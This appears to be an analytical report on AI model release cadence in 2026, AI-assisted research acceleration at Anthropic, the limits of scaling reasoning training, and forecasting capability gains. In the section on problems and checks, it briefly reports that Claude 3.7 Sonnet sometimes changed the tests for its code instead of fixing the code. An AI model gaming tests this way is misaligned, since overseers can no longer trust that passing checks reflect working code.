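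| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the last model in the same line | Days since the last model in either line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – | – |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | – | 61 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 | 42 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 | 21 |
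| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 | 48 |

The first two dates come from the essay *over eight months of progress in two*. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) places Anthropic's April release one week before GPT-5.5. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates the three later Opus models, and Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* dates Fable 5.1. The date for Fable 5 is the date of Anthropic's safety report on the model, and the last date comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

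Neither line sped up during the year. The time between Opus models was 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, and between Fable and Mythos models 63, 84 and 69 days. But Anthropic had one line of flagships in February and two from April. If one line has a new model every *a* days and the other every *b* days, then across both lines:

combined interval = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If one tier has a release every 57 days on average and the other every 72, the two together should have one every 32 days. The actual average from 7 April to 9 November was 31 days. Adding a second tier was therefore enough to nearly halve the interval between Anthropic's releases.

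The table has eight releases up to 22 September, the same number Sullivan counted, but the average gaps differ from his. The gaps that ended in the first half of the year average 31 days and those that ended in the second half average 35, a slight slowdown. Sullivan does not list the models he counted or explain his method. A count that left out Mythos Preview, because so few customers could use it, and included one more model released between June and September would still total eight, but the averages would be 41 and 26 days, close to his.

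The averaging method also affects the result. Dividing the days in each period by the number of releases in the table, instead of averaging the gaps between releases, gives 36 days for the first half and 28 for the second.

The count since September depends just as much on the rule. Anthropic had promised Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within weeks of Opus 5.5, and programmers were using both widely in October. If those two count, Anthropic released a model every 16 days on average between 22 September and 9 November, compared with 48 days between releases if only flagships count. Counting Fable and Mythos separately, although they are the same underlying model, would add three releases to the table's nine.

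### From two models every three days to one every two months

Other published counts differ by a factor of about 40. At one extreme, Tunguz's *model release exhaustion* counted about 20 models a month from major developers. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) included only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) covered five developers, counted each one separately and left out minor versions.

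| Count | Developers | Models | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | "Major labs" | All sizes | From November 2025 | 1.5 days |
| 新智元 | 12 | Flagships | January to 22 September 2026 | 6 days |
| Segreto | 7 | Flagships | First half of 2026 | 8 days |
| 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Flagships | January to 22 September 2026 | 19 days |
| SwiftAlerts | Anthropic | Flagships, without minor versions | Year to June 2026 | 61 days |

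The number of developers has the largest effect on the average time between releases. The 12 developers in the second row include ten Chinese companies, which together released at least 28 flagships. If 12 companies each release a model every 72 days, a new one appears every six days on average. If another 12 companies join them at the same pace, the average falls to three days, even though no company is releasing models more often.

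Segreto's average gap between flagship releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. With seven developers, an eight-day gap means that each released a flagship about every eight weeks, down from 14 weeks in 2025. Eight weeks is close to the interval between Opus models. The typical developer on Segreto's list therefore released flagships more often than a year earlier, even though the Claude dates show no clear acceleration within 2026.

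SwiftAlerts' rule is stricter but hard to apply. It excludes "point releases", yet lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as examples of models that count. SwiftAlerts counts five OpenAI releases in the year to June 2026, although the company released at least six flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It counts none for Meta in that year because it follows the Llama series and misses Muse Spark, which Meta released under a new name in April 2026. It counts only five for DeepSeek in three and a half years because most V3 updates don't qualify.

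Extrapolating from such counts is risky. In September, Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque shared a chart in which the interval between OpenAI and Anthropic models fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. He predicted a new model every day by early 2027. The interval took three years to shrink fourfold, and his prediction requires it to shrink another 18-fold within months, unless he meant to include many more developers.

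### Products, customers and investors

Anthropic has a commercial reason to offer several tiers. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. Most work does not need the best model. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, Tunguz found that 84% of tokens came from models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these reached about 77% of the best models' performance for 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

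A cheaper model can also follow an expensive one quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1 and claimed that it matched the larger model on most tasks and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, the company still recommended Opus 5.5 for everyday use in November, with Fable 5.2 as an adviser on harder problems.

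Competition gives developers a reason to update every tier often. Vercel, whose software lets programmers switch between models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its release (TechRadar, *Teams are moving to new models*, 2026). Within a month of that peak, three quarters of the teams using the model had moved to another. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* adds that six in ten of the teams that switched chose a different developer, and notes that Vercel's customers are not typical, since easy switching is the service's main attraction. Customers can switch so often only because developers keep releasing models, so the data can't show whether the frequent switching or the frequent releases came first.

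Delaying a model's release is expensive because its commercial life is short. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was arguing against government limits on who may use the best models, so he had reason to stress the cost of waiting, but Vercel's figures support him.

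Competition probably affects when a model is released more than how long it takes to make. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7, GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5. A company can't train and test a model in two days, but it can choose when to release one that is nearly ready. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, speaking to CNBC about September's rush, said every company was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays.

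Frequent releases also create work for customers, who must compare models and adapt their software. For example, one way of switching off reasoning in Opus 5 no longer works in Opus 5.5, which also has a lower default effort level. The head of the cloud company Runpod told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem.

Some analysts link the pace of releases to the stock market. Basu (2026) reports in *AI's great divergence* that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic was about to do so on 19 November. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that developers time releases partly to influence investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which analyses private companies, said that both companies had to prove that their spending on computing produced a repeatable process rather than a single success. He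 added that faster releases might only shorten each model's life while costs stayed high.

The release dates offer little evidence that the stock market is a main cause. Both companies had the same incentive, yet by Sullivan's count only Anthropic's interval between releases shortened. Fable 5.2 did appear shortly before Anthropic's planned listing, but it came 69 days after Fable 5.1, a normal gap for that tier. Investors may have influenced the publicity around a release more than its timing.

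### AI doing part of the research

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even in a limited way, a company that benefits should ship models and other products faster (Mollick, 2026). He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

In SwiftAlerts' account of how this might work, Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude. Each version makes the company somewhat quicker at building its successor, though the released model does not change itself. By SwiftAlerts' count, Anthropic's yearly rate of releases had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while DeepSeek's was steady. This matches Mollick's description, but SwiftAlerts warned that more money, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. Arnal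 Dayaratna of the research firm IDC preferred such explanations, telling Sullivan that companies now understood better what customers wanted and faced more pressure from open models.

The months after Mollick's post did not clearly support him. Before June, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. The time between OpenAI's flagship releases had not shortened, but the company had paused some training that summer, and work on the models it released in September had begun long before August.

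Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of the work under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August, and Claude took some part in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic used its own models for these estimates. The share rose while the time between Opus models stayed at around two months.

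The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with one task after another, and Claude takes over 26 days' worth of tasks and finishes them instantly. The project still takes 74 days, so it is only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and a slow training run or a wait for chips could lower it.

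In a public report in August, Anthropic described the overall speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the document. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered that more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. In September, it again found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

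A more detailed outside assessment followed in November from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

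METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). So METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet caused a doubling.

Both numbers are uncertain. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, or that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had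 found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, and agreed that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure.

AI probably contributed less to the first Mythos model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that the extra productivity of Anthropic's researchers was too small to explain it. METR likewise thought other factors had contributed to the late-2025 acceleration.

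A count of public releases would miss much of the later acceleration because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models behind it. It finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could instead suggest one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

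## Grok 4, the ScaleRL study and the limits of reasoning training

Developers could release new reasoning models within months of each other because reasoning training used so little compute that they could easily increase it tenfold. In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that if companies kept increasing reasoning compute tenfold every three to five months, roughly OpenAI's pace from o1 to o3, reasoning training would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs. It could then grow only as fast as those runs, whose compute was increasing about fourfold a year.

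### When the cheap steps run out

The date depends on how far behind reasoning training starts. If the gap is measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and growth in orders of magnitude per year:

years to catch up = gap / (growth of reasoning compute − growth of total compute)

If reasoning training grows tenfold every four months and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the gap between them shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year (3 minus 0.6). Reasoning training that starts at a hundredth of the size of the largest runs therefore catches up in ten months. After that it grows only as fast as they do, so the next tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four, which is within the one to two years that Jason Wei gave for a new pretrained model.

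| Reasoning compute grows tenfold every | Months to close a 100-fold gap | Months to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 | 11 |
| 4 months | 10 | 15 |
| 5 months | 13 | 20 |

Epoch AI did not know how much less compute OpenAI used for reasoning training than for the largest training runs, so it used DeepSeek-R1 as a guide. It estimated that R1's reasoning training took about 1/170 of the compute of the largest runs, and expected reasoning training to reach their scale by 2026. DeepSeek's later figures put R1's reasoning compute at no more than about a tenth of that estimate. If reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months, the correction delays that date by five months.

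This forecast is about compute, and models' abilities may not follow it exactly. Epoch AI noted that better problems and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far. If so, reasoning models could keep improving quickly even if compute budgets grow more slowly. But growth could stall early if developers ran out of suitable problems or had to spend too much on trial runs.

### Grok 4's training run

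Two months later, xAI claimed to have reached this point with Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, about five months after Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on the Colossus cluster, which by then had 200,000 GPUs. The company said it had made its training six times as efficient, collected checkable problems in many fields besides mathematics and programming, and used over ten times as much compute as before.

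It is unclear what "before" refers to. The Information took the tenfold increase to apply to reinforcement learning alone, compared with Grok 3. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* took it to apply to all of training. Elon Musk encouraged the second reading at the launch when he said, according to R&D World, that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase at each new version.

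xAI's own launch slides support the first reading. They indicated that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. If pretraining counts as 1 unit, Grok 3's reinforcement learning was about 0.1 and Grok 4's about 1. The total then rose from 1.1 to 2, an increase of 1.8 times. Musk's hundredfold increase since Grok 2 would really be about eighteenfold.

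Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, that stage would have taken the 200,000 GPUs about 26 days and used more than 800 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1. But Epoch AI based its estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it called "often vague", so the estimate can't be used to verify them.

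xAI also didn't say whether "scale" meant chip time or the number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same chip time yields half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any competing model. Outsiders can't verify this because the competitors don't publish their figures.

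xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, where Claude Opus 4 scored about 8.6%. A version named Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. However, Grok 4 had also learned to use tools such as web search, which Grok 3 had not, and Grok 4 Heavy works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. At launch xAI had not published a description of how it built the model, so the scores aren't enough to tell how much the extra reinforcement learning contributed.

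Grok 4 is therefore fairly good evidence that by mid-2025 a large developer had already made the increases in reasoning training that take little compute, but it is weak evidence of how much the last of them improved the model.

### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts showed scores rising in a straight line with the logarithm of reasoning compute, but the line must eventually level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured where this happens for small models. The team, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and named its preferred training method ScaleRL.

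Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the share of correct attempts gave its pass rate. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the compute used for reinforcement learning so far.
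- R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises. A higher value means that the model gets from a low pass rate to a high one with a smaller increase in compute.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1.

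| Compute | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 24% | – |
| C_mid | 40% | 16 points |
| 10 × C_mid | 56% | 16 points |
| 100 × C_mid | 60% | 3 points |

In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, as in OpenAI's charts. The next increase after the first three rows adds 3 points, although someone who had seen only those rows would expect another 16.

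#### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues found that different methods have different ceilings. The software that writes solutions and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested an error margin of 0.02. A different formula for turning scores into weight updates also raised the ceiling considerably. Longer solutions and larger batches of problems slowed the model's progress at first but led to a higher ceiling.

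Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of its group, as DeepSeek did for R1, made little difference. Having some chips generate solutions continuously while others updated the weights left the ceiling about the same, but the model approached it with less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

The distinction between choices that raise the performance ceiling and choices that improve efficiency is blurry. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the finished ScaleRL method, most versions reached a similar ceiling but differed in efficiency. A change that greatly improves a poor method may therefore add little to a good one.

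#### Predicting a large run from its beginning

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual results followed the prediction closely. They did the same for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

Some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones. Fitting a curve to smaller trials can show this before the main run, which makes planning easier. The trials still have to be large. ScaleRL's took up to 16,000 GPU-hours each, about a sixth of the largest run, so a refresh with a bigger reasoning stage also needs bigger trials.

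However, both predictions covered less than a threefold increase in compute, while the step from o1 to o3 was tenfold. If half of Grok 4's estimated chip time was reinforcement learning, that stage was several hundred times larger than the biggest run in the study. The method may work at that scale, but nobody has published a test of it.

### Why refreshes eventually need a new base

Llama 4 Scout also had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model, and it passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. The choice of base therefore affects both how far reasoning training can go and how much compute it takes to reach a given result. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two models also differ in design and pretraining.

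This limits how much a developer can gain by repeatedly refreshing a model on the same base. Each round moves the model closer to that base's ceiling, so later rounds cost more and add less.

Khatri and colleagues' formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a developer can raise the performance ceiling without a new base by using better methods, new problems or longer solutions. DeepSeek did much of this during its year of updates to V3. But some of the new problems may be too hard for the old base to solve even once. If a stronger base solves them once in 100 attempts, training can reinforce the successful attempts.

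Models from Cursor, which makes programming software, follow this pattern. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training took more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on code-heavy text. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better a model became at predicting text in this stage, the better it performed after reinforcement learning.

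Cursor then refreshed that model as Composer 2.5. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, Cursor was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, using ten times as much total compute. Bob McGrew had expected such a return to pretraining once the easy gains in reasoning ran out.

Cursor has not said that Composer 1.5 had reached its ceiling. Cursor could also change its base model unusually cheaply, because another company had paid to pretrain Kimi K2.5. A developer that pretrains its own models has more reason to keep building on its existing base.

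### What a tenfold increase is worth

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that reasoning training had never been very efficient and had only looked efficient because it started at such a small scale. He compared OpenAI's charts of how AIME scores rise with reasoning training and with inference compute. The last column follows from his readings of those charts.

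| What OpenAI increased | Increase | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's inference compute | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1's reasoning training | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reasoning training, from early o1 to o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in reasoning training thus raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold step is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Ord concluded that training a model ten times as much helps about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens.

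In another OpenAI chart, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, which fits this ratio, though a newer base model may account for some of the improvement. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but that comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI has not said how much reasoning training GPT-5 received.

A threefold saving in tokens is well worth the extra training while reasoning training uses little compute, because the saving applies to every answer the company sells. Once reasoning training is as large as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, and the next multiplies it by 9.2. A developer can reduce the cost somewhat by generating training solutions on chips that sit idle when customer demand is low. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that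 at least one company already does this.

Ord's boldest claim is that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reasoning training. He derived this figure by combining his own ratio with two rough estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, one of them from board games. Any error in the ratio grows greatly over so many orders of magnitude, so the figure is much less reliable than the factor of three.

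He also softened his forecast. In October he expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much reasoning training.

#### Replies to Ord

Before the October post, Ord had argued that most of the gain from reasoning training came from letting models use longer answers. On one mathematics test, he attributed 6 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to better reasoning at the same length and 28 to answers up to 30 times as long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected that reasoning training makes models much better even with the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI thought that the increase in length was a one-off and that later gains would come from the training itself.

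Ord presented the new analysis as evidence against both. Yet by his own figures, a tenfold increase in training raised AIME scores by about 15 points without any extra tokens, which is a substantial gain. His evidence supports only the narrower claim that an equal increase in inference compute raises scores more.

A commenter on Ord's post objected that training and longer reasoning are not interchangeable. A model's score levels off as its answers get longer, and training can raise that level. GPT-5 with a very large inference budget does far better than GPT-4 with the same budget. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that a company then pays for it every time someone uses the model.

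Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Another objection, from a commenter, was that a constant disadvantage shifts the whole line to the right without making it flatter.

Ord accepted this and suggested a different cause. R1-Zero's solutions grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores depend on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope. Developers might therefore gain more from the same compute by keeping solutions shorter, though Khatri and colleagues found that longer ones raise the highest score that training can reach.

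Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 needed less reasoning than its predecessor for the same accuracy, which fits the first point. Even so, the total training budget doesn't depend on Ord's ratio. A tenfold increase in Grok 4's reasoning training would multiply the total by about 5.5, whether it gained 5 points or 50.

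### Problems, checks and long tasks

Compute is of little use in reasoning training without suitable problems. Patel and Kourabi cite Alibaba's Qwen developers, who used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of this training. Each problem had to be new to the model and as hard as it could manage, and the set had to cover a broad range of subjects. Finding such problems takes a lot of filtering and many trial answers. Companies also hire people with doctorates to write them.

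The supply of useful problems also shrinks as a model improves, and it shrinks faster when training works better. ScaleRL permanently removes any problem that the model solves in at least 90% of attempts, because the model has little left to learn from it.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of compute, measured as the number of solutions a model writes:

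solutions written = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

R1-Zero trained on 32 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Experiments on three small models later used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the training budget and then levelled off. On a set of easier problems it reached 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement.

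The number of attempts per problem that helped the model depended on how many problems it had. With 6,000 problems, the model kept benefiting up to 512 attempts each, but with 500 problems it benefited only up to 256, and more attempts made it worse on problems it had not practised. On easier problems, the extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On harder ones, they helped it find rare correct solutions, but very large numbers of attempts wasted compute on problems it never solved.

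Developers can create more training tasks by using another model to judge answers, which makes training possible in fields with no single right answer. Patel and Kourabi describe how OpenAI had more than 260 doctors write criteria for marking answers about health, which a judging model can then apply. However, a bad answer can pass this kind of check more easily than it can pass a mathematical one. Checks run by a program can also fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed the tests for its code instead of fixing the code.

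Time also limits reasoning training, and extra chips do little to help. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took a little over eight days, or roughly 70 seconds each. As companies train models for longer tasks, such as operating a computer for several hours, each step takes longer because the result of an attempt arrives later. If every attempt took an hour and the steps ran one after another, the same number of steps would take 433 days.

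Developers can generate solutions and update the weights at the same time. ScaleRL works best when the model can learn from solutions generated up to eight updates earlier. If each attempt takes an hour, this allows at most eight updates an hour and would cut the 433 days to about 54, which is how long DeepSeek took to pretrain V3.

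## What faster releases imply for forecasts of capability

Release intervals alone can't show how fast models are improving, because a developer can also release smaller improvements more often. The relationship is simple:

rate of progress = gain per release / release interval

Five releases a year that each add 3 points to a benchmark score make as much progress as one release that adds 15. When a company goes from one release a year to five, a forecaster has to find out how the gain per release changed before drawing any conclusion about the rate of progress.

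The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly measures the gain, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's main models as of 1 September 2026. The last column converts each step's gain to points per year.

| Step | Gain (ECI points) | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 716 | 6 |
| o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 120 | 13 |
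| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 113 | 9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −0.4 | 98 | −1 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 28 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.9 | 56 | 19 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 28 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4 | 77 | 11 |

(Epoch AI dates o1 to 17 December 2024, 12 days after OpenAI first released it, which is why the step to o3 takes 120 days here and not 132.)

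GPT-4.5 brought the largest gain in the table but at one of the slowest rates, because OpenAI took almost two years to release it. o3 gained less than half as much in a sixth of the time, so in this case the shorter interval did come with faster progress, at a little over twice the rate.

Releases came even faster after GPT-5, but the rate of improvement did not increase. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released a new model every 56 days and each added 1.8 points, on average. Both the interval and the gain were less than half those from o1 to o3, so the rate was about the same, at 12 points a year. A forecaster who expected each of those six releases to match o3's gain would have predicted a rise of 26 points, but the actual rise was 11.

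The gain between two consecutive models is also a poor guide to the yearly rate of improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the ECI, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals are 154.6 to 158.4 for GPT-5.4 and 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5, so the true gain could be close to zero or more than twice that estimate. A one-point error in the gain changes the yearly rate by 3 points if the models came out 120 days apart, and by 13 points if they came out 28 days apart. The rate also depends on which versions are compared. Over the 49 days between releases, the 2.2-point gain is equivalent to 16 points a year, while the 3.2-point gain between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the ECI record in turn, is equivalent to 24.

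Claude's Opus models show the same scatter. The three releases after Opus 4.6, ending with Opus 5 in July 2026, added 6.6 points in 169 days, a rate of 14 points a year. The rates for individual releases ranged from 5 to 25 points a year.

Changes at the top of the index are even easier to misread as faster progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay in first place was about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves less than 2 points in seven weeks, so a developer needs only a small improvement to take the lead. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far less than the measurement error. With several developers close together, the lead would change often even if none were speeding up.

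### Testing for acceleration

To find out whether progress has sped up, a forecaster has to compare scores with dates over a long period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four metrics, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Taking the logarithm makes an increase from one hour to two count as much as an increase from two to four.

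Epoch AI built the other two metrics itself, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The difficulty with combining tests is that few models have taken all of them, and the tests are not equally hard. Epoch AI assumed that

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has 88%. Once a computer has found the values that best match all the recorded answers, models that took different tests have scores on the same scale.

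Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each metric, from a straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which goes to infinity on a definite date. Because a flexible curve can fit old data closely, Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error in its predictions of the next six months' scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

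Progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics. On those three, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep as the other.

In the September data, the ECI scores of models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year and those of reasoning models by 14. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at 6 points a year. Reasoning training therefore brought both a one-time gain and a faster rate of improvement that lasted at least two years. A forecaster who treats the one-time gain as part of the yearly rate will expect too much, because the step from GPT-4o to o1 includes that gain and later steps don't.

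Several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters more for longer forecasts, because a straight line and an exponential that agree for the past two years can be far apart five years later.

#### How frequent releases can look like acceleration

Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model once a year, the public's best model is up to 12 points behind, and 6 on average. If the company starts releasing every two months, the average gap falls to 1 point. The public's model has gained 5 points on the internal one, although research inside the company is no faster. Anyone who tracks the best public model day by day will see a year in which progress seems to jump from 12 points to 17.

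Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a straight line between each record and the next and reading off a value for every day. In the example, the slope is then 12 points a year before and after the change. The method also stops a month with five releases from counting five times as much as a month with one. It assumes steady progress between records, which nobody can check, but Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with three other ways of preparing the data.

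The acceleration therefore isn't an artefact of shorter release intervals, but reasoning training may not be its only cause. Epoch AI pointed out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, so the curves don't show how much each contributed.

#### Where progress did not speed up

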